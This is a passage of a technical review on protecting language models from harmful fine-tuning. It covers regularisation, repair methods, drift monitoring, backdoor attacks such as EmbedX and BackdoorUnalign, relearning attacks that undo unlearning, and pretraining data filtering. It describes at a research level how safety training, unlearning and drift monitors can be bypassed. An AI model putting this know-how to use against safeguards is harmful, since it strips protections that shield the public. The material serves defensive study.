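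Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, proposed a training framework that adapts the strength of such regularisation to the safety risk. In a simple scheme of this kind, a risk score r between 0 and 1 would set the penalty for each batch:

β = β_low + r · (β_high − β_low)

With β_low = 0.1 and β_high = 2, a batch that looks harmless gets a penalty weight of 0.1, and one with a risk score of 0.5 gets 1.05. A false alarm therefore reduces how much the model learns from the customer's data but doesn't stop the job. An attack that the risk score misses gets only the weak penalty, so the protection depends on how accurate the score is.

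Adaptive penalties are closer to drift detection than Lisa is, since a measurement triggers the response. But a provider should not judge the outcome by the same quantity it penalises, because in Lu and colleagues' stress tests the penalised measure of drift barely changed while safety collapsed.

### Repairing the model afterwards

If drift detection flags a model after fine-tuning has finished, the provider can discard the model or try to repair it. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) repairs only two layers and uses the repair only for suspicious requests.

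To choose the layers, they scale the weights of one layer at a time in the original safe model, up and down by 10% and by 20%. They count how often each altered model refuses harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "kill time". A layer's score is

κ = the larger, over α = 0.1 and 0.2, of (refusals when scaled up − refusals when scaled down) / α

Suppose that strengthening a layer by 10% gives 30 refusals and weakening it by 10% gives 22, while the same changes at 20% give 34 and 20. Dividing each difference in refusals by the scaling fraction gives 80 and 70, and the layer's score, κ, is the larger of the two, 80. A positive score means that strengthening the layer increases refusals, and a negative score means that it reduces them. SLDR trains a LoRA addition to the layers with the highest and lowest scores, using 100 harmful requests with safe answers.

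When a request arrives, SLDR compares the model's internal activity with stored activity from harmful and harmless prompts:

score = average of [ cosine with a harmful prompt − cosine with a harmless prompt ]

If the score is above 0, the repaired layers answer the request. Otherwise, the customer's fine-tuned model answers it unchanged.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on film reviews with up to 20% harmful data, SLDR lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 11.5% to 0.1%. Task accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 92.4% without the repair. Lisa left 1.7% of answers unsafe in the same test but lowered accuracy to 74.2%. On Mistral-7B, SLDR cut unsafe answers from 49.4% to 0.1%.

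The design fits Cao and colleagues' finding that models can usually still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after their refusals have weakened. But the damaged model remains in use and answers every harmful request that scores below the threshold, so an attacker who can disguise a request can bypass the repair.

Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a software library that measures lost refusals, applies a repair and tests the model again. A gate releases the repaired version only if it passes set safety thresholds, and the operator can roll back to an earlier version. The simplest repair adds a multiple of a safety direction to the damaged weights:

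θ_repaired = θ_damaged + α · (θ_aligned − θ_base)

where θ_base is the original chat model and θ_aligned is a version with extra safety training. This takes seconds, because it involves no further training of the damaged model.

The library's test results show why a provider has to measure each model. One pass of LoRA training on harmless programming data lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%, but Qwen3-4B's by only 0.3 percentage points. Adding the safety direction brought the Llama model's rate back to 68.0%. Negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method that here trains the model away from harmful answers, brought it to 99.1%. A rate so far above the original may mean that the model also refuses harmless requests, which SafeTune measures separately.

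In the same tests, Lisa, AsFT, TAR and several similar methods barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not carry over between model families. This conflicts with the results reported in the Lisa and AsFT papers. Seth and colleagues ran each test only once, but a provider would still be unwise to adopt any of these methods without testing it on its own model.

One of their case studies also shows that general safety tests can miss a specific harm. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, however, the share of biased answers rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Repairing the model and then steering its internal activity raised the general refusal rate to 97.5%, higher than before fine-tuning, but 83.3% of answers to the lending prompts were still biased.

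### When a defence makes the damage worse

*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that some defences can increase the damage that fine-tuning on harmless data does to a model's safety behaviour. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after training on harmless medical or financial data.

| | Medical | Finance |
|---|---|---|
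| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| RepNoise | 10% | 88.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 9.5% | 78.5% |

(Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier training.)

The paper's explanation is that Vaccine disturbs the embeddings along the gradient of the task loss, which pushes the model's internal activity towards harmful behaviour when the data contains no harmful examples. Vaccine's designers meant it for safety training on refusals, so the 99% result is evidence against using it during a customer's fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about using it to harden a model beforehand.

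Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning combines a simulated disturbance with a limit on drift. An inner loop searches in several small steps for the disturbance that most increases the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of a frozen safe reference. Training then makes the model resist that disturbance. A second penalty keeps the model's internal activity close to the reference's, with more weight on the layers that have drifted most. With both parts, attack success was 4.0% after medical fine-tuning, 2.0% after finance and 2.5% after programming, compared with 4.5% before any fine-tuning. The model also scored 0.78 on a programming test, compared with 0.72 after ordinary fine-tuning.

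This is the published method that comes closest to combining adversarial training and drift measurement in one procedure. But it uses drift to set a penalty rather than to raise an alarm, and its main results concern harmless data.

Most of the safety loss happened within the first 50 to 250 training steps, so a monitor that runs at the end of each pass through the data could detect it too late to stop it. Average CKA, where 1 means no change, stayed above 0.988, so an alarm set at 0.95 would have missed the loss.

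### Defences from different stages

Defences at different stages may miss the same attacks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, tested five pairings of attacks and defences from different stages, on models with 1 billion to 4 billion weights. All the attacks planted backdoors.

| Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EmbedX, which hides a trigger in the token embeddings | Vaccine, RepNoise or BackdoorAlign, before the attack | The triggers worked 98% to 100% of the time in all nine tests |
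| BackdoorUnalign, which switches off refusals after a long quotation | Antidote, which deletes suspect weights | Attack success fell in one of five models and rose in three |
| BackdoorUnalign | Safe LoRA | Attack success fell by 8 to 26 points in four of five models |
| LoRATK, which merges a backdoored adapter with a useful one | Safe LoRA | Attack success fell by at most 4 points, and was at least 87% afterwards |
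| BackdoorUnalign | BEAT, which looks for requests that alter the model's refusals | At a 5% false-alarm rate, BEAT caught at most 2% of triggered requests |

(Antidote is a different method from AntiDote, the hardening method with a learned attacker.)

Antidote failed most seriously on a version of Llama-3.2-3B that had no safety training. The trigger worked on 64% of harmful requests before the repair and 98% after it, and compliance without the trigger rose from 4% to 88%. A provider that repaired this model and did not test it again would have released a model less safe than the damaged version.

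The experiments support the paper's conclusion that a defence designed for one stage rarely stops attacks from another. EmbedX is a harsh test, however, because its trigger changes how the model classifies film reviews, which none of the three defences is meant to prevent. The tests with BackdoorUnalign also used only 50 harmful requests. The paper recommends combining defences across stages and describes Vaccine and Lisa as complementary, but its experiments did not test the two together.

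### A combined procedure

The following procedure is an assembly of published parts. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Harden the model.** Simulate several kinds of attack, including LoRA and mixtures of harmful and harmless data. Check that the hardened model is still useful.
2. **Store the reference.** Keep the hardened weights and record their internal activity on a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. The original model is the wrong reference, because hardening itself causes drift.
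3. **Calibrate.** Fine-tune many copies of the hardened model on harmless data and many on harmful data. Measure the drift and test the answers at several points in each run. Set the alarm thresholds from these runs, then check them on data and attacks that played no part in setting them.
4. **Monitor.** Measure each customer's model early and often, always against the stored reference. Track final-layer activity on harmful requests, and test some answers directly.
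5. **Stop or correct.** After an alarm, pause the job and return to the last version that passed. Continue with a stronger penalty or more refusal examples, or reject the job if the data looks malicious.
6. **Retest.** Test the finished model on new harmful requests, on harmless requests that sound alarming, and on risks specific to the customer's field. Repeat this after any repair.
7. **Learn from failures.** When an attack gets past the monitor, add it to the simulated attacks and harden the next version against it.

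Calibration is the most important step because it would show whether hardening makes attacks easier to detect. However, confirming a very low false-alarm rate takes thousands of harmless fine-tuning runs. A provider with fewer runs can still set a rough threshold if an alarm leads to further tests rather than automatic rejection.

For the retest, *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) provides DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless one-line prompts. The margin of error on a refusal rate is at most about 1.4 percentage points with 5,000 harmful prompts, compared with about 17 points with 35. But the harmless prompts come from MMLU, so they would not show whether a repaired model has begun to refuse innocent questions that sound dangerous.

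Adding missed attacks to adversarial training can work. Tamirisa and colleagues greatly improved TAR's resistance to mixed-data attacks by including one in the attacks simulated during training. Each newly hardened model needs its own reference and calibration for drift detection, because the old thresholds were set for a different model.

### Hosted fine-tuning

All seven steps are possible when the provider runs the training. Suppose a customer uploads 2,000 examples. The provider screens them, starts from the hardened model and measures drift every 25 training steps. At training step 100, the final-layer activity on harmful requests crosses the threshold, so the provider pauses the job and tests the model's answers. If the refusals have weakened and the data looks harmless, the provider can go back to training step 75 and continue with a stronger penalty. If the tests show no damage, it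 lets the job continue and records a false alarm.

When a provider runs the fine-tuning, the extra time gained from hardening matters less than the argument for pairing the two defences suggests, because the provider can refuse to serve a model that becomes harmful halfway through a job. Hardening is more useful combined with a limit on training. If a defence lasts 500 steps, a provider can cap the job at 300, whereas an attacker who holds the weights can continue to 1,000.

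The cap has to cover all of a customer's jobs on the same model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested an attack that used two successive rounds of training on ten harmless questions and answers. The attack lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74% to 6% and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's from 100% to 22%. Screening the data for harmful content would probably not have stopped it. A provider that compares each new version only with the previous one could also miss damage that builds up over several jobs.

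A provider can use Lisa, AsFT or SLDR without the customer's cooperation. Lisa increased training time by about 8% and memory use by about 3 gigabytes in Huang and colleagues' tests. SLDR adds a short training run for each customer's model and a check on every request. Since the published results conflict, a provider could start with the hardened model, a cap on training and a thorough retest, and add a penalty only if its own calibration runs show a benefit.

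### Downloaded weights

If an attacker has downloaded the model, drift detection, Lisa, AsFT and SLDR no longer protect it, and only hardening still works. The defender can then use the calibration runs to estimate how long the hardening will last.

Controls in the surrounding software, such as limits on which tools a model may use, stay in place when the weights change, unless the attacker also controls that software. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on AI systems in use, monitoring and output filtering each fail on their own against a person who fine-tunes the model, but verifying which model is running can succeed.

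Verification would help, for example, a hospital that pays an outside company to run a hardened model. The hospital could require proof that the weights in use match the developer's release. The proof would have to be independent because, according to the study, a capable adversary could submit a different model for evaluation or alter the reports. Verification does not affect an attacker who runs the model privately.

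People who download a model for legitimate work can still run the whole procedure themselves. The developer could help by publishing the reference measurements and suggested thresholds with the weights. An attacker could use this information to train a model that stays below the thresholds, but an attacker working privately has no monitor to evade. The risk is greater if a website uses those thresholds to screen uploaded models.

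## Whether unlearned knowledge returns under later fine-tuning

In most tests, later fine-tuning brought back much of the knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove, often within a few dozen training steps. Some methods from 2026 slow this recovery, and a few combinations nearly stopped it during a long attack, though only on small sets of questions.

### How unlearning methods work

Unlearning methods differ mainly in how they train on the forget set. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. It minimises

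L_GA = average of log p(x) over the texts x in the forget set

where p(x) is the probability the model gives to the text. Each step makes hazardous text less likely, but the loss has no lower limit, so a long run can ruin the model. Gradient difference limits the damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it takes effect. Its loss is

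L_NPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ( −β · log[ p(x) / p₀(x) ] )

where p₀ is the original model's probability and β controls how soon the push fades. The gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by 2σ(β · log[p/p₀]). This factor starts at 1. With β = 0.1, it has fallen to 0.24 by the time the log-probability of a text has dropped by 20.

RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, changes the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. For each token t in the forget set it lowers

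‖h(t) − c·u‖²

where h(t) is the activity at one layer, u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c is a large number. A second term keeps the activity on retain text close to its original value. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, describe the effect as flooding the model with noise that obscures its access to the knowledge.

Another experiment replaced the random direction with one linked to truthfulness. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, compared with a fall to 25.6% with the random direction, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. Methods of this kind lower the score by adding a strong signal, which can cover up knowledge without deleting it.

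### Telling hidden knowledge from absent knowledge

In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the unlearned model and tests it again. The result can be expressed as

recovered share = (score after attack − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

A model that scored 64% originally, 27% after unlearning and 60% after the attack has recovered 89% of the points it lost. But if the attacker trained the model on a biology textbook, it may have learned the facts from the book, as a model that had never known them would.

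Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate these cases. They split a set of facts, such as the dates of historical events, into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group gives little help with the other. The developer unlearns both groups, the attacker fine-tunes on only one, and the test covers only the other. If the held-out facts return, the attacker's data did not supply them, so they were probably still in the weights. They found that the leading methods of the time had recovery rates above 88%.

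Łucki and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about RMU in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Fine-tuning on unrelated data and removing a single direction from the model's activations each restored accuracy on hazardous questions, though neither attack supplied the facts needed to answer them. The WeightWatch experiments also recovered much of an RMU model's biology score without fine-tuning.

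An attack can supply the knowledge it seems to uncover. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) reset the input vectors for 140 names in a small model, which lowered its recall of related facts to 6%. Copying in the vectors from other models raised recall to between 77% and 82%. Doing the same in a reference model trained on text without those names raised recall from 3% to 60%, so the copied vectors carried many of the facts themselves. The first model's recovery is therefore not clear evidence that the facts had survived in its deeper layers.

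### LOCUS

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tried to make unlearning more precise and harder to reverse. Their method, LOCUS, has three stages:

1. **Find the parts of the network that matter.** Pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, and swap the activity of one part of the network at a time between the two. A part matters if the swap makes the model less sure of the right answer to the hazardous question, or surer of it when given the harmless one.
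2. **Remove the relevant directions.** Within those parts, find the directions in which activity differs between the paired questions. Take out whatever overlaps with directions that ordinary text uses, then replace each weight matrix W with W(I − λQQᵀ), where the columns of Q are the remaining directions and λ sets the strength.
3. **Train a little more.** Take 100 further unlearning steps that change only about 1% of the weights in those parts. Before each step, remove the part of the update that would affect ordinary tasks.

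For example, with λ = 1 and a single direction (0.6, 0.8), the second stage cancels the input (3, 4), which lies along that direction, and leaves (4, −3) unchanged.

On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.8% to 37.8% and accuracy on MMLU by 2.5 percentage points. Gradient ascent lowered biology accuracy to 38.9%, but MMLU accuracy fell by 10.6 points. Das and Roy then attacked the unlearned models by training LoRA adapters on 100 WMDP biology questions.

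| Accuracy on hazardous biology | Before the attack | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 64.1% |
| Method that edits internal activity | 42.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% |

The recovered share was 85% for gradient ascent and 25% for LOCUS after 25 steps, and 99% and 76% after 100. Recovery took about five times as many steps to get a little past 50% with LOCUS, and the score was still rising when the attack ended. The pattern was the same on Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini. Das and Roy therefore claim that LOCUS delays recovery, not that it deletes the knowledge.

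None of the methods had brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the knowledge was available before the attack. Das and Roy also don't report checking whether their 100 training questions were unrelated to the test questions, so some of the recovery may be new learning. However, the same questions had much less effect on the LOCUS model in the first 25 steps.

Low probe accuracy after unlearning does not guarantee that the knowledge will stay gone under fine-tuning. The probing experiment used probes trained to read the right answer from the activity in Qwen3-8B's middle layers. These probes were about 68% accurate after gradient ascent but only about 31.5% after LOCUS, which looks like real erasure. Yet 100 steps of fine-tuning restored three-quarters of the lost accuracy. Either the knowledge survived in a form the probes could not read, or the model relearned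 it from very little data.

### Recovery from harmless data of the same sentence form

An attacker may be able to restore unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning on harmless text. In *BLUR*, a 2025 benchmark, forgotten answers seemed to return most readily when that text was close to them in topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that BLUR's comparison had given the closest data more training steps. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best result at any step, most of the advantage disappeared. On a test about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

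They suspected that sentence form mattered more than topic. They measured it as

similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other) / (length of the longer sentence)

so that "cat" and "cart", which differ by one edit, have a similarity of 0.75.

The main experiment used TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers took a Llama-2-7B chat model trained on the whole dataset and made it unlearn ten of the authors. After further fine-tuning, they tested whether it could again give those authors' full names. The first of two fine-tuning sets contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test questions. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

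For all three unlearning methods tested, fine-tuning on questions about other authors restored the forgotten names much better than fine-tuning on questions about the right authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the questions about the right authors recovered nothing even with long fine-tuning, although they contained those authors' names. The questions about other authors restored the names within a few steps.

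This is a particularly clean test with held-out facts. The names were invented, so the model could not have learned them elsewhere. They were also absent from the fine-tuning data that restored them, so the model must have kept them through unlearning.

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by separating the fixed wording of an answer ("The full name of the author is") from the name itself. They tracked

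loss ratio = average loss on the fixed wording / average loss on the name

and found that it rose steadily during unlearning. The model was mostly learning not to produce the familiar sentence. Fine-tuning on the same kind of sentence restored the wording, and the name came with it.

This explanation suggests a simple remedy: paraphrasing the questions before unlearning. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite them in varied forms, which halved their similarity to the attacker's questions. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrased set, the names did not return at any point in the attack. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. Its answers about the remaining authors scored 0.41 for similarity to the originals with paraphrasing, compared with 0.10 without it.

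The remedy may work less well outside this test. The model had learned each invented fact from a few rigidly worded sentences, whereas a large model's original training data describes real biology in many ways. The attacker in the test also used only one sentence form, and an attacker who knew about the paraphrasing could vary the wording too.

In hosted fine-tuning, such questions would probably pass the provider's screening, like the harmless-looking data that weakens refusals.

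### Unlearning in minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why so little training undoes unlearning in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded the activity of Llama-3.1-8B on a forget set and ranked its components, the directions along which the activity varied, by how much variation each accounted for. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones.

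Gradient ascent changed mainly the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change in the minor components. The same pattern appeared with the other unlearning methods they tried. Their approximate theory gives the recovered share of the change in component k as

1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activity along that component, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. Suppose c·σₖ² is 0.05 for a dominant component and 0.0005 for a minor one. After 100 steps, the attacker has reversed 99% of the first change and 5% of the second. By this formula, 10,000 steps would reverse 99% of the second change too. Xiao and colleagues argue that such a long attack would still fail, because minor components differ so much between examples that the attacker's gradients along them would cancel out. Both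 arguments assume that the model responds almost linearly to changes in its weights.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activity before computing the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, vₖ⟩ vₖ

where the vectors vₖ are the average direction of the activity and its top components. If the activity is (10, 1) and the dominant direction is the first axis, the loss depends only on the 1. Combined with RMU, the loss becomes ‖P(h) − c·u‖².

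MCU can also modify MLP Breaking, which targets the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that researchers think store facts. MLP Breaking trains each block's output to be at right angles to the original output. Xiao and colleagues paired it with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), a 2025 method by Sondej and Yang that removes common directions from each unlearning update, and with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for weights where small changes do not undo the unlearning.

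They tested these combinations with the held-out-facts design. The forget sets covered 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions from WMDP. After unlearning all the facts, they fine-tuned the model on 80% of them for 100 passes and tested it on the other 20%. They recorded the highest accuracy reached during the attack, averaged over ten passes. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

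| | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, after attack | Biology, unlearned | Biology, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% | 29.0% | 69.0% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

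The last row is among the best results for unlearning so far. The held-out biology facts barely returned after 100 passes, and the MMLU score fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. Even when starting accuracy was matched, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered post-attack accuracy from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology.

Most of the improvement came from CIR, however. MCU made little difference to RMU on its own, and SAM worked better than MCU on cybersecurity. A fifth of the biology set is only about 29 questions, so a gap of a few points between methods may be due to chance. Xiao and colleagues also chose the number of components to remove partly based on accuracy after relearning, which favours their method.

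They also tried a harsher attack, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's internal activity. Accuracy on the held-out facts reached only 28.7% for cybersecurity and 28.0% for biology. Nobody with the original model would need this attack, but it is a useful stress test for a method that works by changing internal activity.

The held-out-facts design also does not test the simplest attack, which is to train on all the facts. A low score on the held-out questions suggests that an attacker would have to find and teach each missing fact, but it does not show that teaching them would be difficult.

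### Removing one skill from an open-weight model

In November 2026, Proud and Fram looked for an edit that would do more than lower accuracy on a question set. Developers had to be able to apply it to a finished model, and it had to withstand both fine-tuning and refusal ablation and leave neighbouring skills intact. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, such as facts about geography and film directors, and Perl programming. They tested existing methods on models with 67 million to 8 billion weights, and none met all three requirements.

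Some facts were still in the model and had only become harder to retrieve. Qwen3-8B, trained to refuse certain geography questions, refused all 159 in the test. A much smaller model then suggested possible answers, and Qwen3-8B was asked whether each one was correct. When the right answer was on the list, Qwen3-8B picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the unedited model. This evidence is weakened by the fact that, over all 159 questions, the small model's most frequent suggestion was right slightly more often than Qwen3-8B's choice. The result for RMU is clearer. In the deepest edits, the model's accuracy at ranking possible completions fell to between 47% and 60%, but it still identified the true answer every time when asked yes-or-no questions.

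The Perl experiments tested a skill, which researchers can measure by running the model's programs. Proud and Fram used RMU on Qwen3-8B, aiming to remove about half of its Perl ability while keeping its Python and Bash ability. When they edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which left little chance of stopping near the target. Edits to several layers met the target without measurable side effects in at most two of five runs.

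Edits to a single layer met the criterion in all five runs. The attacker then fine-tuned each edited model on eight examples, and all five models regained at least half of their lost performance.

Eight examples are too few to teach a programming language from scratch, so the model must have retained much of its Perl ability. But it also still knew Python and Bash, which may have helped it relearn Perl quickly. The TOFU result is better evidence about what the weights contain, because the model knows nothing similar that would help it relearn an invented name.

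Unlearning and attacks can both look stronger during training than they are in the released model, because the released weights are rounded. Developers usually train with 32-bit numbers but release weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which can lose changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In two unlearning runs, the drop in the likelihood of correct Perl programs was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than during training. Rounding also weakened the gentlest attack, which used eight examples and the lowest learning rate, and 82% of the performance it recovered disappeared in 16-bit tests. With a learning rate ten times higher, almost all of the recovered performance survived, so rounding would not stop an attacker. Evaluators should still test the file that people will download.

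Proud and Fram also tried four methods that, like LOCUS, first locate the relevant weights or features. None clearly beat edits that skipped this step. In one experiment, models edited with a method called PISCES resisted recovery, but so did several models in which the same edit was applied to randomly chosen features, so the resistance may have come from the general disruption the edit caused. This matters for LOCUS because Das and Roy compared their chosen parts of the network with random ones when measuring forgetting, but not when measuring recovery.

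### From "recovered quickly" to "never removed"

Fast recovery of unlearned knowledge is good evidence that the knowledge survived, because a few fine-tuning examples contain little information. The evidence is weaker when the attacker's data overlaps with the test or when the model has closely related skills.

Fine-tuning can also raise a score by changing how the model answers test questions. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the gradient ascent model scored 69.0% on held-out biology after fine-tuning, compared with 64.0% for the original model. Restored knowledge cannot explain the extra 5 percentage points. Their accuracy measure is the average probability the model gives to the right answer, so training on similar questions may have made the model more confident in answers it already favoured. A good control would run the same attack on a model that never learned the facts and subtract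 its gain.

Slow recovery is much weaker evidence that knowledge is gone, because a damaged model may learn everything more slowly. Proud and Fram checked for this by teaching their PISCES models eight invented facts. The edited models learned five and the unedited model learned six, which rules out a complete loss of the ability to learn but not a smaller one.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) point out in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* that a large change in a model's sensitivity to its weights is evidence that the model has been altered, but does not prove that the knowledge is gone. They compared twelve unlearning methods by how much they changed this sensitivity on different kinds of text. Methods that seemed to forget equally well could differ greatly on this measure. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed the sensitivity by 7.1% for hazardous text, 6.0% for safe text from the same fields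 and 0.2% for general text, so it disturbed neighbouring knowledge almost as much as its target.

### What a fixed attack budget can establish

Nearly all of these experiments attack each model with the same data for the same number of steps. This is a fair way to compare methods. Safety is a claim about every attack that someone could afford, which Proud and Fram express roughly as

highest score over all attacks within budget B and all question formats ≤ τ

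where τ is the highest acceptable score. An experiment tries only a few attacks, and the best of them gives a lower bound on the score that an attacker could reach. One successful attack can therefore refute a claim of safety, but a series of failures cannot prove it.

Whether LOCUS appears to hold up depends on the number of fine-tuning steps. If a developer considered a score of 50% on hazardous biology acceptable, LOCUS would pass after 25 steps, with 44.5%, and fail after 100, with 58.4%. Its lead over gradient ascent also shrank, from 16.5 percentage points to 6.1. The retests of TAR were similarly sensitive to the attack setup, as attacks that had failed with one set of training choices succeeded with slightly different ones.

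A failed attack is informative only if the same attack works on a model it should break. Proud and Fram skipped the relearning test for one method because their attack restored less than half of what ordinary RMU had removed. If they had run the test, a low score might have reflected a weak attack rather than a good defence.

The training budget should also reflect how long a real attacker could train. The third stage of LOCUS takes 100 training steps, and for Qwen3-8B it ran in under 12 minutes on a single GPU. At a similar speed, an attacker could train for more than 12,000 steps in a day.

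## Models that never learned the harmful material

A model trained without hazardous material can still learn it from an attacker's data, but fine-tuning on unrelated text does not recover knowledge the model never had. Developers can produce such a model by filtering the data used for pretraining, the first stage of training. They can also approximate one by making a finished model unlearn the material, then training a new model to imitate it.

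### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying how much text on hazardous biology the data contained.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model compiled from papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the rest and removes those it classifies as hazardous. Filtering all the data this way took 0.83% as much computation as training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only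 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the other options. The "mixed" filter in the table used the strict version for the first 500 billion tokens and both stages for the last 50 billion.

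| | No filter | Strict filter | Mixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly, and the mixed filter even raised the average, though such small differences may be due to chance.

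The attackers then trained each model on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, in two passes that took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering resisted the attack for more than ten times as long as the best defences applied after training. They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains LoRA adapters to turn the model's internal activity on harmful text away from its original direction.

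The difference between filtering and circuit breaking was even clearer when the fine-tuning data was harmless. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which had evidently left the knowledge in the weights.

An attack of ten thousand steps is long by the standards of this research, but cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of this length takes about ten GPU-hours, or $50, if the attacker already has suitable data. Getting the data may be harder. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

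### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An attacker could exploit this by connecting the model to a search tool, although anyone with such a tool could also read the results directly.

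Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts how the model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. They also held up better than models with filtering alone against prompts containing 16 worked examples and against direct manipulation of their internal activity. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

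The researchers rewrote the hazardous papers to contain false information and mixed them into the data for the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

Filtering also seems better at keeping out harmful knowledge than at preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a model can be rude or willing to help with a crime without knowing any particular facts, whereas it learns specialised science from a small share of its training documents.

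### Filtering at different scales

Nobody appears to have published a replication on a language model with more than 6.9 billion weights. The 2026 studies used series of smaller models to test how the effect changes with size.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical tokens inside them. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Their largest document-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

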